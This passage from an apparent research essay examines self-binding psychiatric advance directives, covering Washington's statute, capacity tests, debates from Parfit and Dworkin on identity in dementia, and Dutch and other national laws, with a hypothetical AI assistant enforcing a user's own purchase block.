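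The English judges were ruling on refusals of treatment that could save a life, where doubt about whether the refusal still stands is a reason to treat the patient. When someone has consented in advance to being locked up, such doubt is more naturally a reason to let them go. Maya's assistant would also have an unusually complete record of what she did. If she spent two healthy years asking it to let large purchases through, that would be good evidence that she no longer meant the block to apply.

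### Washington's statute, step by step

The Washington State Legislature's *Mental Health Advance Directives* (2023), chapter 71.32 of the state's code, opens with findings that people with mental health disorders disagree about whether they want to be able to revoke a directive while incapacitated. The law, which dates from 2003, therefore requires each signer to choose whether they can.

Suppose Maya, who lives in Seattle, signs a directive before a notary or two adult witnesses. For it to be valid, she must choose whether she can revoke it only while she has capacity or even when she lacks it. Under the first option, she accepts that she may receive treatment "even if I object at the time". Under the second, she risks cancelling the directive during an episode and then not getting the treatment she specified, even if she wants it. She chooses the first option and consents to 14 days in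 hospital, the longest period she can agree to.

While a person is well, she can revoke her directive with any written statement that makes her intention clear. The revocation takes effect for each hospital or clinician when they receive the statement. If she accepts or refuses something that conflicts with the directive, she waives that provision but doesn't revoke it. This distinction would suit an AI assistant, because a healthy user who wants to buy one expensive laptop may still want to keep her block on expensive purchases.

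In October, Maya's sister takes her to a hospital, and Maya refuses to be admitted. The law presumes that she has capacity. A court can decide that she lacks it if Maya or her agent (the statute's word for a proxy) asks it to. Two health care providers can also decide this together without a court, as can one provider and one mental health or substance use professional. In either case, one of the two must be a psychiatrist, psychologist, psychiatric nurse practitioner or physician assistant working with a psychiatrist. The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 71.32.110* (2024), a later version of this provision, keeps the same arrangement but changes the wording for physician assistants.

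At least one of the professionals must examine Maya in person. Whoever requests the assessment must promptly tell her about it and explain that she can ask a court to decide. The assessors have 48 hours to finish. Until they do, staff can't treat her without her consent unless some other law allows it. If they miss the deadline, she legally counts as having capacity and the hospital loses its authority over her, which gives it a reason to finish on time.

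Once she lacks capacity, the hospital can admit her only if a physician, physician assistant or psychiatric nurse practitioner on its staff records in writing that she needs inpatient evaluation or treatment and that no less restrictive setting would do. If she has appointed an agent, the agent must also consent. Her advance consent counts only while the hospital substantially follows her other written instructions about inpatient care.

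The directive can't authorise more than 14 days of inpatient care in any 21-day period. Staff must reassess her capacity within 120 hours of admission, or sooner if she seems to have recovered it. She can also request a reassessment, which staff must carry out within 120 hours, but treatment may continue in the meantime.

If the assessors find that she lacks capacity and she still refuses, she can immediately ask a judge to order her release. She can also challenge the directive's validity in court. Once anyone with the authority to decide finds that she has capacity, her March consent is no longer grounds for keeping her. She can stay only if she agrees now or the separate law on involuntary commitment applies. The directive remains in effect for a future episode.

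Washington's chapter also gives patients a way to leave, which greatly weakens the word "irrevocable". If a patient without capacity asks to leave and also takes some action that shows she wants to, the hospital must discharge her and staff may not restrain her to prevent it, unless she is involuntarily committed. The directive therefore mostly binds people who protest but don't try to leave, so it may still help an ambivalent patient but would do little for a determined one.

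None of this would require Maya's assistant to follow her instructions. The official form has space for instructions about personal affairs and whom to notify, but her treatment providers need not act on them. The chapter places its duties on health professionals, facilities and agents, and gives no legal force to instructions addressed to a software company.

### What the capacity rule does on the third day

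In Washington, capacity determines whether Maya's March decision takes precedence over her October one. Srebnik and Kim recommend the most widely used test of capacity, developed by Paul Appelbaum and Thomas Grisso. It assesses whether a person can express a choice, understand the facts, appreciate how those facts apply to them, and reason about the options.

On the third day of an episode, Maya can express a choice forcefully. She understands what mania is, probably better than the person assessing her. She can also reason, pointing out that she slept badly before her last exam and no episode followed. Her difficulty is with appreciation. She knows that short sleep and a sense of mission preceded her previous episodes, but she doesn't believe that the same thing is happening now. One assessor might conclude that she lacks capacity. Another might see a tired, talkative woman who disagrees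 with her sister, and the presumption of capacity would favour that view. Maya goes home, and she may have spent the money by the time everyone agrees that she can't decide for herself.

Srebnik and Kim discuss letting patients define their own starting point, such as when they make delusional comments or spend a large sum in a short time. In their study, 62 of 106 people (58%) did so. Most of them chose the point when they used crisis services or went into hospital, which is rather late for Maya's purposes. Srebnik and Kim also warn that an episode may not follow the usual pattern, and that a vague description may leave clinicians unsure whether the starting point has been reached.

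Washington's form allows such triggers, but a trigger only activates the directive. If Maya objects while she still has capacity, her objection overrides the directive, even if the signs she chose appear exactly as she predicted.

Another option is to demand better reasoning when more is at stake. Srebnik and Kim describe a "risk-sensitive" approach, in which clinicians consider finding a person incapable when the likely harm of the person's decision markedly outweighs its benefits. Clinicians still have to test the four abilities, because otherwise the result would depend only on whether the person agreed with the doctor.

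An AI system could easily make the same mistake. Maya's assistant activates her directive based on her messages and sleep records. If it also treated them as proof that she lacks capacity, no objection could succeed, even after a false alarm.

### The case for holding someone who is "spiralling"

Standing and Lawlor (2019), in *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care*, argue that this early phase is when clinicians should enforce a self-binding directive. Their proposal is for people with severe episodic illnesses who have relapsed before. If such a person is relapsing and refuses the treatment they asked for, clinicians should follow the directive even if the person would pass an ordinary test of capacity, unless there is enough evidence of a genuine change of mind.

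They offer four arguments, which they intend to work together. The first is that a patient, like a guitarist, can be more or less competent. Maya may be above the legal threshold in October but less competent than she was in March. Clinicians could compare the two levels directly or set a higher threshold for anyone who wants to revoke a carefully considered directive.

Their second argument is that the directive protects what the person cares about most, such as relationships and reputation, which a relapse may permanently damage. The third is based on soft paternalism, the view that we may stop people briefly to check that they are acting voluntarily and know the risks. In a familiar example, a passer-by who can't warn a man about to walk onto a damaged bridge may hold him back, but must let him cross if he knows about the damage. Standing and Lawlor think that clinicians can likewise treat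 a relapsing patient and then, once she is stable, let her change or cancel the directive.

The last argument addresses the worry that forcing treatment on someone is worse than failing to treat them. On this view, doing harm is generally worse than allowing it, but not always. A father who lets his baby starve is no better than one who smothers her. Doctors have a duty of care to a vulnerable patient who foresaw this situation and asked for help with it, so ignoring her directive may amount to neglect.

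To tell whether a patient has genuinely changed his mind about a directive, clinicians should look for evidence that he has reconsidered it, such as sound reasoning about the plan itself, and should ask why he didn't cancel it sooner. Standing and Lawlor imagine a patient called Jack. In one version, he makes an appointment to cancel his directive and explains why. In the other, the police have arrested him, a friend reports that he has stopped taking his medication, and he tells the psychiatrist that he doesn't need it any more. The first Jack has reconsidered his plan, while the second may just strongly want to be left alone.

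This is a sensible test, and it doesn't require judging whether Jack's final decision is wise. But it disadvantages people who put things off. Some opponents in the Bipolar UK survey feared they would forget to update the document, and anyone who did would look just like the second Jack. So would someone who discovers only when the directive takes effect that they can't bear it.

The bridge comparison also has a weakness. The passer-by needs only a minute to ask a question, whereas a psychiatric team may hold and medicate a patient for days before asking one. The argument is strongest for brief, reversible interventions. A two-day hold on Maya's purchases is much more like stopping a man at a bridge than a fortnight in hospital is.

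The idea of degrees also needs a limit, because people are usually less competent when tired, in love or slightly drunk, and nobody thinks their most clear-headed past decision should always override what they want at those times. Standing and Lawlor's safeguards provide much of that limit. The patient must start the process herself while in remission, must have relapsed before, and may bind herself only to treatment that has already worked for her. The directive needs a time limit, regular review and approval by a medical-legal body. It could also include a clause, adapted from a proposal by the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser, stating how much restraint the patient will accept before clinicians must abandon the directive. Maya's instructions meet some of these conditions, but nobody has reviewed or approved them.

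### The case against: borderline personality disorder

*Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* concerns people who have intense, rapidly changing emotions and often impulses to harm themselves. Some of these patients come to Swedish emergency units and agree to admission only if it is compulsory, because they fear they will otherwise leave and act on a suicidal impulse. Swedish law does not provide for this use of compulsory care, but most of the psychiatrists the researchers had studied earlier recognised the practice.

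Such a patient usually has capacity when she makes the request, and she may well still have it when she asks to leave. If she does, holding her means overruling a competent adult. According to the paper, this might be defensible if it clearly helped her, but the evidence suggests otherwise. Clinical guidelines advise against long admissions, and according to English guidance, taking over a patient's decisions may weaken her ability to cope with later crises. Compulsory care may also teach her that threatening suicide is the way to get help.

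The paper also argues against the idea that the earlier request expresses the patient's authentic self. People's desires change, and a desire can be destructive and still authentic. If clinicians decide that the earlier wish is the real one because they approve of it, they are being paternalistic, even if they describe this as respect for autonomy. If her sincere changes of mind never count, a patient risks becoming "a prisoner of her previous self".

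The paper's objection concerns R in the earlier sum. If letting the patient leave does no more harm than keeping her, R is zero and clinicians should not hold her at any level of q. The objection is therefore powerful for this group but limited beyond it. The paper takes no position on other diagnoses and accepts that self-binding may suit manic episodes in which patients lose capacity.

Standing and Lawlor's safeguards would also exclude most of these requests. The patients ask for compulsion during a crisis, often without evidence that it has helped them before, whereas Maya wrote her instructions between episodes. The two papers still disagree about who should bear the risk when capacity is uncertain. Standing and Lawlor accept a small chance of overruling a genuine change of mind in order to prevent relapse. *Against Ulysses contracts* treats uncertainty about either capacity or benefit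 as enough to rule out compulsion. Maya's capacity is uncertain on her third day, so her diagnosis alone doesn't settle which view should prevail.

The worry about coping skills also applies to milder AI locks. Someone who relies on an assistant to handle every late-night urge may get less practice at resisting one, though the evidence for this worry comes from hospital care, not software.

### Does an irrevocable directive sign away a right?

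The American legal objection concerns what a person gives up when signing. In *Dr. Jekyll's Waiver of Mr. Hyde's Right to Refuse Medical Treatment* (Anderson 2003), a doctor with two personalities signs a Washington directive at his wife's suggestion. He doesn't realize that Mr. Hyde, his other self, will then have no right to refuse medication. Anderson argues that someone who signs an irrevocable directive not only consents to treatment but also gives up the usual freedom to withdraw that consent later.

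In *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990), the US Supreme Court recognised a constitutional interest in refusing unwanted treatment. People can give up a fundamental right only voluntarily, knowingly and intelligently, meaning that nobody forces them, they know they have the right, and they understand the consequences of losing it. Anderson accepts that Washington's witness requirement protects signers against pressure, but nobody has to tell them that a right is at stake or explain the risks and alternatives.

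In the closest precedent, *Rogers v. Okin* (1979), a Massachusetts mental hospital would admit patients only if they signed a form stating that their care might include injected medicines. A federal court held that signing it did not waive the right to refuse treatment, because the patients had no real choice and the wording didn't make clear what they were giving up.

As remedies, Anderson proposed that an independent "rights advocate", such as a lawyer or social worker, explain the waiver and certify having done so, and that the form state plainly that the signer may be giving up a constitutional right. Twenty years later, the chapter's 2023 text contained neither provision.

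There are good replies to the waiver problem. Washington forbids anyone to require a directive as a condition of care, so signers there have the choice that the patients in *Rogers* lacked. The form also states the most important consequence, that treatment may go ahead over the signer's objection. Someone who can leave the hospital has given up less than the word "irrevocable" implies. *The Choice to Limit Choice* examined the problem and still recommended that other states adopt provisions similar to Washington's, partly because they allow for a personal plan.

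These replies make the statute easier to defend, but Anderson's remedies are still useful. Jeffrey Swanson, a sociologist at Duke University, describes a difficult case in The Chronicle's *For Washington patients with serious mental illness, a little-known right*. A woman with schizoaffective disorder had written that she was willing to go into hospital and that electroconvulsive therapy was the only treatment that worked for her in a crisis. When the crisis came, she objected loudly to both. To Swanson, enforcing such a directive looks like forced treatment without the protections of a commitment hearing. Enforcement would have been easier to defend with a record that someone independent had explained exactly this situation to her beforehand.

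An AI company could easily meet the same standard. Before Maya locks her purchase block, the assistant could show her the message she will probably send in October, tell her it won't work, and ask whether she still wants the lock. A general line in the terms of service about "wellbeing interventions", which most users would accept without reading, would be much closer to the form in *Rogers*.

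## Does an advance instruction still count if the person has changed?

Rules about capacity determine who may cancel an instruction, but they don't explain why it should bind someone who has changed a great deal since signing it. Philosophers have mostly debated this question in relation to dementia, and one patient in particular.

As a medical student, Andrew Firlik met Margo, who had Alzheimer's disease. *Advance Directives* (Carter, 2022) recounts that she painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in what seemed a random order and didn't appear to remember people's names. Firlik called her "undeniably one of the happiest people" he had ever known. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin later imagined that Margo had signed a directive years earlier, when she was well, refusing life-saving treatment if she ever developed dementia. In this hypothetical, she now has pneumonia,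 which antibiotics would cure, and in some versions she asks for them. Should her doctor follow the directive and let her die?

People who want to treat Margo tend to run three reasons together:

- She is a different person from the woman who signed, so the directive is someone else's.
- She is the same person, but she no longer holds the values behind it.
- The woman who signed couldn't have known what life with dementia would be like.

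If Margo is now a different person from the one who signed the instruction, the signer had no right to decide for her, however well informed the signer was. If Margo is the same person and only her values have changed, the signer did have that right, and the dispute is about whether it lasts. The objection that the signer didn't know what the later state would be like covers even fewer cases, because it doesn't apply to anyone who has already been in that state.

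### Is she the same person?

The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave the different-person argument its modern form. His *Reasons and Persons* (1984) starts from direct psychological connections, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or keeping a belief or desire. "Connectedness" means having such connections to oneself at another time. It comes in degrees, since a person today may have thousands of connections to their self of yesterday, or only one. "Continuity" is an overlapping chain of strong connections, so it can link a person to an earlier self with whom they have almost no direct connections.

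Suppose, for illustration, that a woman loses a tenth of her remaining connections to her present self each year. Each day is still strongly connected to the next, so her continuity is unbroken. But fewer than half of today's connections survive after seven years (0.9^7 ≈ 0.48), and about an eighth survive after twenty.

Parfit argues that psychological connections matter more than being the same person. His argument relies on an imaginary operation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* also describes. A surgeon transplants each half of a patient's brain into a different body, and both people wake up with her memories and character. One person can't be identical to two, so strictly speaking she is neither of them. Yet she has as much reason to dread a painful operation on either of them as on herself. If so, the psychological connection is what she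 cares about in surviving, and identity usually accompanies it.

The objection begins with the fact that nobody can refuse treatment on a stranger's behalf, so the signer's authority over Margo depends on their being the same person. If what matters in being the same person is psychological connection, that connection can be weak. *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) argues that when a morally important fact holds to a lesser degree, we can more plausibly give it less importance, and in extreme cases none. We already think this way about relatives, to whom we owe less as they become more distant. Severe dementia destroys most memories, plans and convictions, so on this reasoning the directive has little authority left, because the signer is close to making decisions about someone else's treatment.

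Parfit was more cautious than this summary suggests. He said his view of identity supports such claims but doesn't entail them, and that later selves might inherit commitments, as some people think children inherit their parents'. He also thought "Is this still me?" can be an empty question. Once we know which connections remain, there may be no further fact to discover, so a hospital can't settle Margo's case by finding out whether she is still the person who signed.

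His best-known example even supports the opposite conclusion. A young Russian socialist expects to inherit land and wants to give it to the peasants. He signs a document that will do this and can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. In middle age he loses his ideals and asks. She may feel still bound, because she made her promise to the young man and only he could release her. The weak connection between the young man and the older one prevents the older one from cancelling the promise, yet the same weakness is supposed to free Margo from her directive. The stakes also differ, since the Russian's document gives away an estate, whereas Margo's would end the life of the woman it now governs.

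Parfit also recognized that many self-binding promises can be explained without treating a person's earlier and later selves as separate. If a smoker makes a friend promise never to hand over a cigarette, the smoker's later begging doesn't cancel the promise, because addiction clouds judgement. Maya's instructions have the same justification. Parfit added that, on most views about what people deserve, the cause of a change in character matters as well as its size. This becomes important when an AI system has caused the change.

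### Three answers to the identity objection

Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, in *Deciding for Others* (1990), set a threshold for remaining the same person that almost anyone still conscious meets. By that standard, Margo's directive is her own. They set it low partly because a high threshold would disrupt contracts, marriages, property and criminal liability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, they accept that a directive could not govern a new person. But they think brain damage severe enough to end someone's identity will usually leave no person at all, and that the signer then has "something like a property right" over what remains, much as people have over their own corpses.

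This works well for permanent unconsciousness, since the patient has no present wishes that could conflict with the directive. It works less well for a patient who has lost the abilities of a person but, unlike a corpse, still enjoys music. A low threshold may be convenient for contract law, but a doctor can't use it to decide how much weight an old refusal should have against the patient's present life.

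David DeGrazia questions whether we are essentially persons. If we are essentially human organisms, or minds of some simpler kind, we can lose the abilities of a person and still exist, just as an adult can stop being a student and still exist. This counters the claim that Margo has literally been replaced, but Parfit can agree that she is the same organism and still say that the psychological connections that matter are nearly gone.

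DeGrazia therefore adds that the earlier self can strengthen her stake in the later one by seeing the years of dementia as a true part of her life story. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this odd, because it would let people partly choose how much concern for their own future is reasonable. Whether a future toothache will be mine doesn't depend on whether I include it in my life story.

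Jeff McMahan, in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), holds that the same individual survives dementia, but that concern for one's future self should weaken as the psychological ties do. He still concludes that Margo should not be treated, even though her interests are now largely separate from the signer's. In his view, the earlier self was rational and autonomous, and her interests belong to the longer, unified part of the life, so they should prevail over what he regards as the slight interests of a severely demented patient.

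The argument depends heavily on that last premise, which is doubtful for someone as contented as Margo. Agnieszka Jaworska, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, argues that a patient's substantial interest in living should override a weak earlier preference to die, such as a wish not to complicate life for relatives the signer didn't much like. More controversially, she thinks it should override a serious preference too, because a period of senility at the end can do only limited damage to an otherwise successful life, whereas the present patient stands to lose everything.

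The three answers make it hard to claim that Margo's directive is void simply because another person wrote it, though none of them refutes Parfit's point about degrees.

### Dworkin's case for the directive

Dworkin's argument about Margo depends on her remaining the same person after she develops dementia. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), he admits that if identity doesn't survive dementia, he would have to abandon many of his arguments.

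Dworkin argues that we respect people's choices, even harmful ones, because autonomy lets people shape their lives according to their own character and convictions. The fact that people usually know their own interests best can't be the whole reason, since we also let people smoke when they themselves think it is bad for them. Someone with serious dementia has lost the general ability to shape her life in this way, although she may still be able to make particular decisions. She had it when she signed the advance instruction, and a decision about how her life should end is exactly the kind that autonomy protects. Dworkin calls the right to make such decisions in advance "precedent autonomy".

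Dworkin uses two cases to argue that an advance refusal should override a later request only if the person has lost capacity. In both, a Jehovah's Witness has signed a document refusing blood even if he later asks for it. In the first, he is in his right mind when he needs a transfusion, and he pleads for one because he finds that he wants to live. Dworkin would give it to him, even if he will be appalled tomorrow. In the second, an accident has deranged him and he demands the blood. Dworkin thinks that giving it to him violates his autonomy if he will recover and be appalled. The difference must lie in his capacity, because Dworkin's answers differ even if the man would regret the transfusion in both cases.

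That is a good argument for holding Maya to her instructions during an episode, but it doesn't apply to Margo. The cases show that future regret isn't enough to justify refusing someone who is competent, but not that regret is irrelevant, because both men will be around later to feel it. Margo will never be horrified later that a doctor cured her pneumonia. Dworkin replies that the regret is only evidence that the man hadn't changed his mind while competent, but it could equally matter because it means someone is still there to be wronged.

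In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin adds an argument based on Margo's own good. He distinguishes experiential interests, which are in having enjoyable experiences, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life go well as a whole, such as raising children successfully or avoiding a degrading end. Past experiential interests no longer count, so there is no point in giving a grown woman dolls because she once liked them. But a critical interest can outlast the ability to think about it. If a sailor loved his wooden boat, it makes sense to preserve it for his sake after he dies. Dworkin argues that letting Margo die likewise serves her most important interests, even though she no longer understands them.

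### What Margo wants now

Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, objects that the doctor is deciding about the patient in the room. Nothing done today can improve Margo's past, and she will be the one who dies of the pneumonia. Dresser also thinks compassion and the protection of disabled people matter alongside autonomy. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she accuses Dworkin of adopting the common picture of dementia as horrible and degrading, when many patients' lives are nothing like that.

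The example of the sailor's boat partly answers this, since it shows that past interests can still count. But preserving a boat doesn't kill anyone. To win the argument, Dworkin has to show that the signer's critical interests outweigh a present interest in staying alive, and he can't do that with the boat example.

Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, disputes Dworkin's claim that people with dementia, like Margo, can no longer generate critical interests. Someone can value something without being able to organise their life around it. A woman in the middle stages of Alzheimer's may be too confused to plan a visit to her daughter and still be convinced that family matters. Valuing is also more than wanting. People think they are right to hold their values, their self-worth is tied to them, and the importance of what they value doesn't depend on how it makes them feel.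 If a patient still values things in this way, her carers should help her act on those values and can set her earlier ones aside.

The outcome then depends on evidence missing from Firlik's description. Margo enjoys painting, and she probably meets Jaworska's test if she would be ashamed to abandon a picture or thinks it ought to be finished, but she may not if painting is merely pleasant. Seana Shiffrin requires less. She argues that the ability to make choices and exercise one's own will deserves protection even without lasting values. *Advance decisions in dementia* also defends some right to present autonomy because of the sense of liberty it gives patients.

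Carter considers and rejects a reply Dworkin could make. The reply is that nobody would want to be held to values they expressed under a powerful hallucinogen, and dementia also alters the mind, so Margo's present values may not be genuinely hers. Carter answers that illness and tragedy disrupt most people's lives, so coherence over a whole life is a poor test of which values are authentic, and decision-makers should look at the patient's settled dispositions now. The drug comparison also has the same weakness as Dworkin's second Witness example, because the drug, unlike dementia, wears off.

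Gligorov and Vitrano (2011), in *The Impact of Personal Identity on Advance Directives*, give the clearest version of the objection from changed values. They accept that Margo is still the same person, but they would let her doctor set her directive aside because she no longer prizes independence, a core value it expressed. They would uphold a directive, such as a Ulysses contract, when the illness is temporary and autonomy is likely to return, because the old values will probably return too.

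Their test avoids a good deal of metaphysics, but it has an awkward result. Margo signed because she expected dementia to change what she cared about, and that change now disqualifies her instruction, so she could never have written an effective one. Some people will accept this because they think nobody should be able to arrange the death of a contented future self. They should then admit that they are limiting the signer's authority rather than working out what she meant.

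Bae (2018), in *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients*, tries to respect both the signer's authority and the patient's present state by treating a directive as conditional on the signer's reasons. Suppose Margo refused treatment because she thought dementia would take away her self-awareness and her ability to plan. Her carers should check whether it has, and treat her if it hasn't. If it has, her refusal stands even if she is happy, because she never gave unhappiness as her reason. This is a sensible way to read an unclear directive, and it gives people a good reason to write down why they are refusing something. But it assumes that the signer's reasons still have authority after she has changed, which Dresser and Jaworska deny.

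### Could she have known what it would be like?

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul describes experiences that teach people something they couldn't have learned any other way and also change what they care about, such as having a first child or becoming a vampire. Someone facing such a choice can't decide by imagining whether she would like her life afterwards, because she can't imagine it accurately and what she likes may change.

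Dementia plausibly fits the description. If Margo refused treatment because she expected to be miserable, she relied on a prediction that she was badly placed to make. But Paul's argument doesn't apply to every reason for refusing. A woman might refuse because she wants her savings to go to her grandchildren, or because she doesn't want to have led a life without memory. Neither reason is a prediction about how she will feel. The later Margo isn't a better judge of the two lives either. Gligorov and Vitrano observe that she is happy partly because she can no longer compare her condition with her earlier one.

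Evidence suggests that people misjudge life with illness, often expecting it to be worse than it is. For *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (2005), Jason Riis and colleagues asked dialysis patients and matched healthy people to record their moods on handheld computers for a week. The patients were about as happy as the healthy group, although healthy people expected them to be much less happy.

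Choices about treatment show a similar gap. In *Attitudes to Chemotherapy* (1990), Maurice Slevin and colleagues asked people whether they would accept a gruelling course of treatment for three more months of life. Among people newly diagnosed with cancer, 42% said yes, compared with 10% of a matched group without it. In *Prospective Study of Health Status Preferences* (2006), Terri Fried and colleagues followed 226 older people with advanced illness for up to two years and found that they became more willing to accept treatment that would leave them disabled.

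Most preferences are nevertheless fairly stable. In *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (2014), Catherine Auriemma and colleagues found 24 studies with usable figures, and in 17 of them more than 70% of preferences stayed the same over time. If 70% of preferences last, three in ten instructions are out of date. Seriously ill patients were more consistent than healthy older people, and refusals of treatment lasted better than requests for it. These findings are more reassuring for someone who writes a refusal after becoming ill than for someone who writes one at 50, in good health, and does not revisit it.

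Peter Ditto and colleagues, in *Context Changes Choices* (2006), found that older people wanted less life-sustaining treatment soon after a hospital stay than before it. Several months later, their wishes had mostly returned to earlier levels. A directive written just after discharge may therefore record a temporary preference.

People often don't notice that their wishes have changed. For *False Memories for End-of-Life Decisions* (2008), Stefanie Sharman and colleagues interviewed 401 older adults twice, a year apart. On average, 23% had changed their wishes about a treatment, and about three-quarters of those people believed they had wanted the same thing all along. Advice to update a directive whenever one's wishes change is of limited use to people who can't tell that they have, so a fixed review date would work better.

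These studies involved people who could still answer questions about treatment. Researchers can't ask a patient with advanced dementia whether she endorses what she signed, so the studies provide little direct evidence about Margo. Some patients, unlike Margo, are frightened or distressed for much of the day, and a signer could also underestimate how much she will suffer.

### The Dutch test case

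The dispute reached the Dutch courts over a patient who was much less contented. She was 74 and had learned in 2012 that she had Alzheimer's disease. She wrote a request for euthanasia and later revised it. In it, she said she didn't want to live in a nursing home for people with dementia, but she also wrote that she wanted euthanasia at her own request, when she thought the time was right. By the time she entered a nursing home in 2016, she could no longer make that judgement. She often said she wanted to die, but at other times she said it wasn't yet time.

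Her doctor consulted the family and two independent physicians and decided to act on the written request. She put a sedative in the woman's coffee without telling her. When the doctor began the lethal injection, the woman pulled back, and her relatives held her while the doctor finished.

Since 2002, Dutch law has allowed doctors to act on a written euthanasia request from someone who can no longer express their will, provided that the other legal conditions are met. A review committee found that this doctor had not acted with due care, and a medical disciplinary board gave her a warning. Prosecutors then brought the first criminal case against a doctor under the 2002 law, and a court in The Hague cleared her in 2019.

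On 21 April 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld that outcome and set aside the disciplinary ruling. It held that a written request can replace a spoken one in advanced dementia if it asks for euthanasia for when the patient can no longer express her will. Doctors may interpret the request in light of the circumstances and needn't stick to its literal wording. They must still watch what the patient says and does, because this may show that her condition isn't the one she had in mind when she wrote the request.

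The ruling is close to Bae's conditional reading. It gives the earlier self authority, as Dworkin would, and treats present behaviour mainly as evidence of whether the condition has been met. But it is a poor test of Margo's case. Dutch law also requires the patient to be suffering unbearably now, with no prospect of improvement, so no doctor could lawfully give euthanasia to a woman as happy as Margo based on an old document. This gives the present patient much of the protection that Dresser wants. A request for euthanasia also differs from a refusal of antibiotics because no Dutch doctor has to grant the request.

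The Dutch committees that review euthanasia changed their guidance later in 2020 to match the ruling, but few doctors have relied on it. Only six of the 427 dementia cases reported in 2024 involved patients in an advanced stage who could no longer decide for themselves.

Canada has a different rule. Since 2021, its law has let some dying patients who have arranged a date for assisted death waive the need to consent again if they lose capacity first. If the patient then refuses or resists by words, sounds or gestures, the doctor must stop, although an involuntary response to touch doesn't count. Under that rule, the Dutch woman's recoil might well have required her doctor to stop.

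American laws on lethal medication prevent this conflict from arising. *Four End-of-Life Options to Avoid Living with Advanced Dementia* (2026) explains that patients must have capacity when they ask for the medication and must be within six months of death. People with dementia typically lose capacity before they are that close to death, so they typically can't meet both requirements at once.

### Why people with bipolar disorder seldom raise it

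The identity worry is prominent in academic writing on self-binding directives but much rarer among the people who might use them. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* compares research from Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom between 2017 and 2021, and reports "few or no worries" about a lack of identity between the past and present self. Participants talked about practical matters, such as whether anyone would find the document in a crisis and whether a bed would be free.

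This counts against the idea that people with episodic illness experience themselves as two people taking turns. Parfit's argument also gives little reason to see Maya that way, because it needs psychological connections to be weak and most of hers are strong. In October she remembers March, loves the same sister and will probably recover most of her ordinary judgement within weeks. Even the opponents in the Bipolar UK survey who defended their thinking during an episode defended it as their own judgement, not a second self's.

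The finding can't show that the philosophical worry is mistaken. Most of the studies drew their themes from what participants said, so many participants may never have considered the question. People planning for a crisis also speak as the earlier self, whose authority is in dispute. And agreement among people who expect to recover is weak evidence about people who won't.

For Maya, the more likely problem is a slow change between episodes, while she is well. She might come to see her mission as an ordinary religious vocation, or stop trusting her sister. She would have the right to rewrite her instructions, but if she is like the older adults in Sharman's study, she may believe that the instructions already say what she wants.

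## Have courts and hospitals enforced advance instructions?

Even if Maya's instructions are valid, up to date and still what she wants, they have no effect unless someone follows them. Medicine has decades of experience with this problem. The law often lets clinicians override a psychiatric directive, and clinicians who should follow one often don't know it exists.

### Whom does a directive bind?

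*An International Comparison of Psychiatric Advance Directive Policy* (Gloeckler, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) places the laws of eleven jurisdictions on a scale from guiding to binding. At the guiding end, clinicians should consider the person's preferences but may decide otherwise, while at the binding end the directive must be followed. Northern Ireland and New South Wales are not on the scale because neither has legal provisions for psychiatric directives.

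In Germany, a binding directive requires clinicians to respect the patient's refusals. In the Netherlands and Washington State, it binds the signer, whose advance consent can stand even if she later objects. Maya needs a directive that binds both her assistant and herself, so that the assistant keeps the purchase block in place and she can't lift it.

| Jurisdiction | Force of a psychiatric directive | When others may override it |
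|---|---|---|
| Victoria | Guides clinicians | Whenever the treating psychiatrist decides otherwise |
| Scotland, India | Carries weight | After a reasonable objection, by a set method |
| England and Wales, Switzerland, Virginia | Partly binds clinicians | When the patient is in hospital involuntarily |
| Germany | Binds clinicians to refusals | Danger to the patient is not enough |
| Netherlands, Washington State | Binds the signer to advance consent | When the patient is a danger to herself |

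Psychiatric directives are usually harder to make than medical ones and have less legal force. In the Netherlands, Scotland and India, a professional must certify that the person has capacity when writing a psychiatric directive. The Netherlands and India don't require this for a medical one. Gloeckler and colleagues think the requirement may be reasonable in the Netherlands, where staff may later treat the signer against her will and may follow the directive more readily if a colleague has checked it. They find it harder to defend in Scotland, where the directive doesn't bind the signer and certification may deter people from making one. Virginia requires a provider to certify the signer's understanding only if she consents in advance to treatment over her own later objection.

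In Virginia, two professionals normally have to confirm that a patient has lost capacity before a directive takes effect, but the signer can choose beforehand that one clinician's confirmation is enough for admission to a psychiatric hospital. In Victoria, a psychiatric directive instead takes effect when the patient enters hospital involuntarily.

Medical and psychiatric refusals differ most in whether they can be overridden. All eleven jurisdictions let people refuse life-sustaining medical treatment in advance, but only Germany protects psychiatric refusals to the same extent when the patient is a danger to herself. In Switzerland, according to a three-country study by Gloeckler and colleagues, doctors treating an involuntarily committed patient need only take her psychiatric refusals into account, while her refusals of other treatment remain fully binding. Doctors could therefore give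 her an antipsychotic she had refused in advance, but not dialysis.

This reflects a fear that people will use psychiatric directives to make suicide easier. The fear is reasonable, but refusing dialysis also leads to death, and the law lets people refuse it in advance if they had capacity when they wrote the refusal. Someone with bipolar disorder may have just as much capacity when she is well, and she probably knows more about the treatment she is refusing than a healthy person who rules out a ventilator.

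### The Dutch route from signature to treatment

If Maya lived in Utrecht, she would write her self-binding directive with the clinician responsible for her care, who would also sign it. An independent physician would assess her capacity. Besides the contents already described, the directive would have to state when compulsory treatment must stop, and a care plan would accompany it.

In October the signs she described appear and she refuses treatment. Her directive still doesn't authorise anyone to treat her. The clinic first has to go through most of the ordinary procedure for compulsory care, which Nauta and Meynen (2025), in *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*, set out:

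1. A public prosecutor starts preparing a petition and appoints a medical director, a psychiatrist who handles the legal side of compulsory care at an institution.
2. The medical director appoints an independent psychiatrist. This psychiatrist sees Maya and reports on her symptoms, her likely diagnosis, the harm her disorder may cause and the care needed to prevent it.
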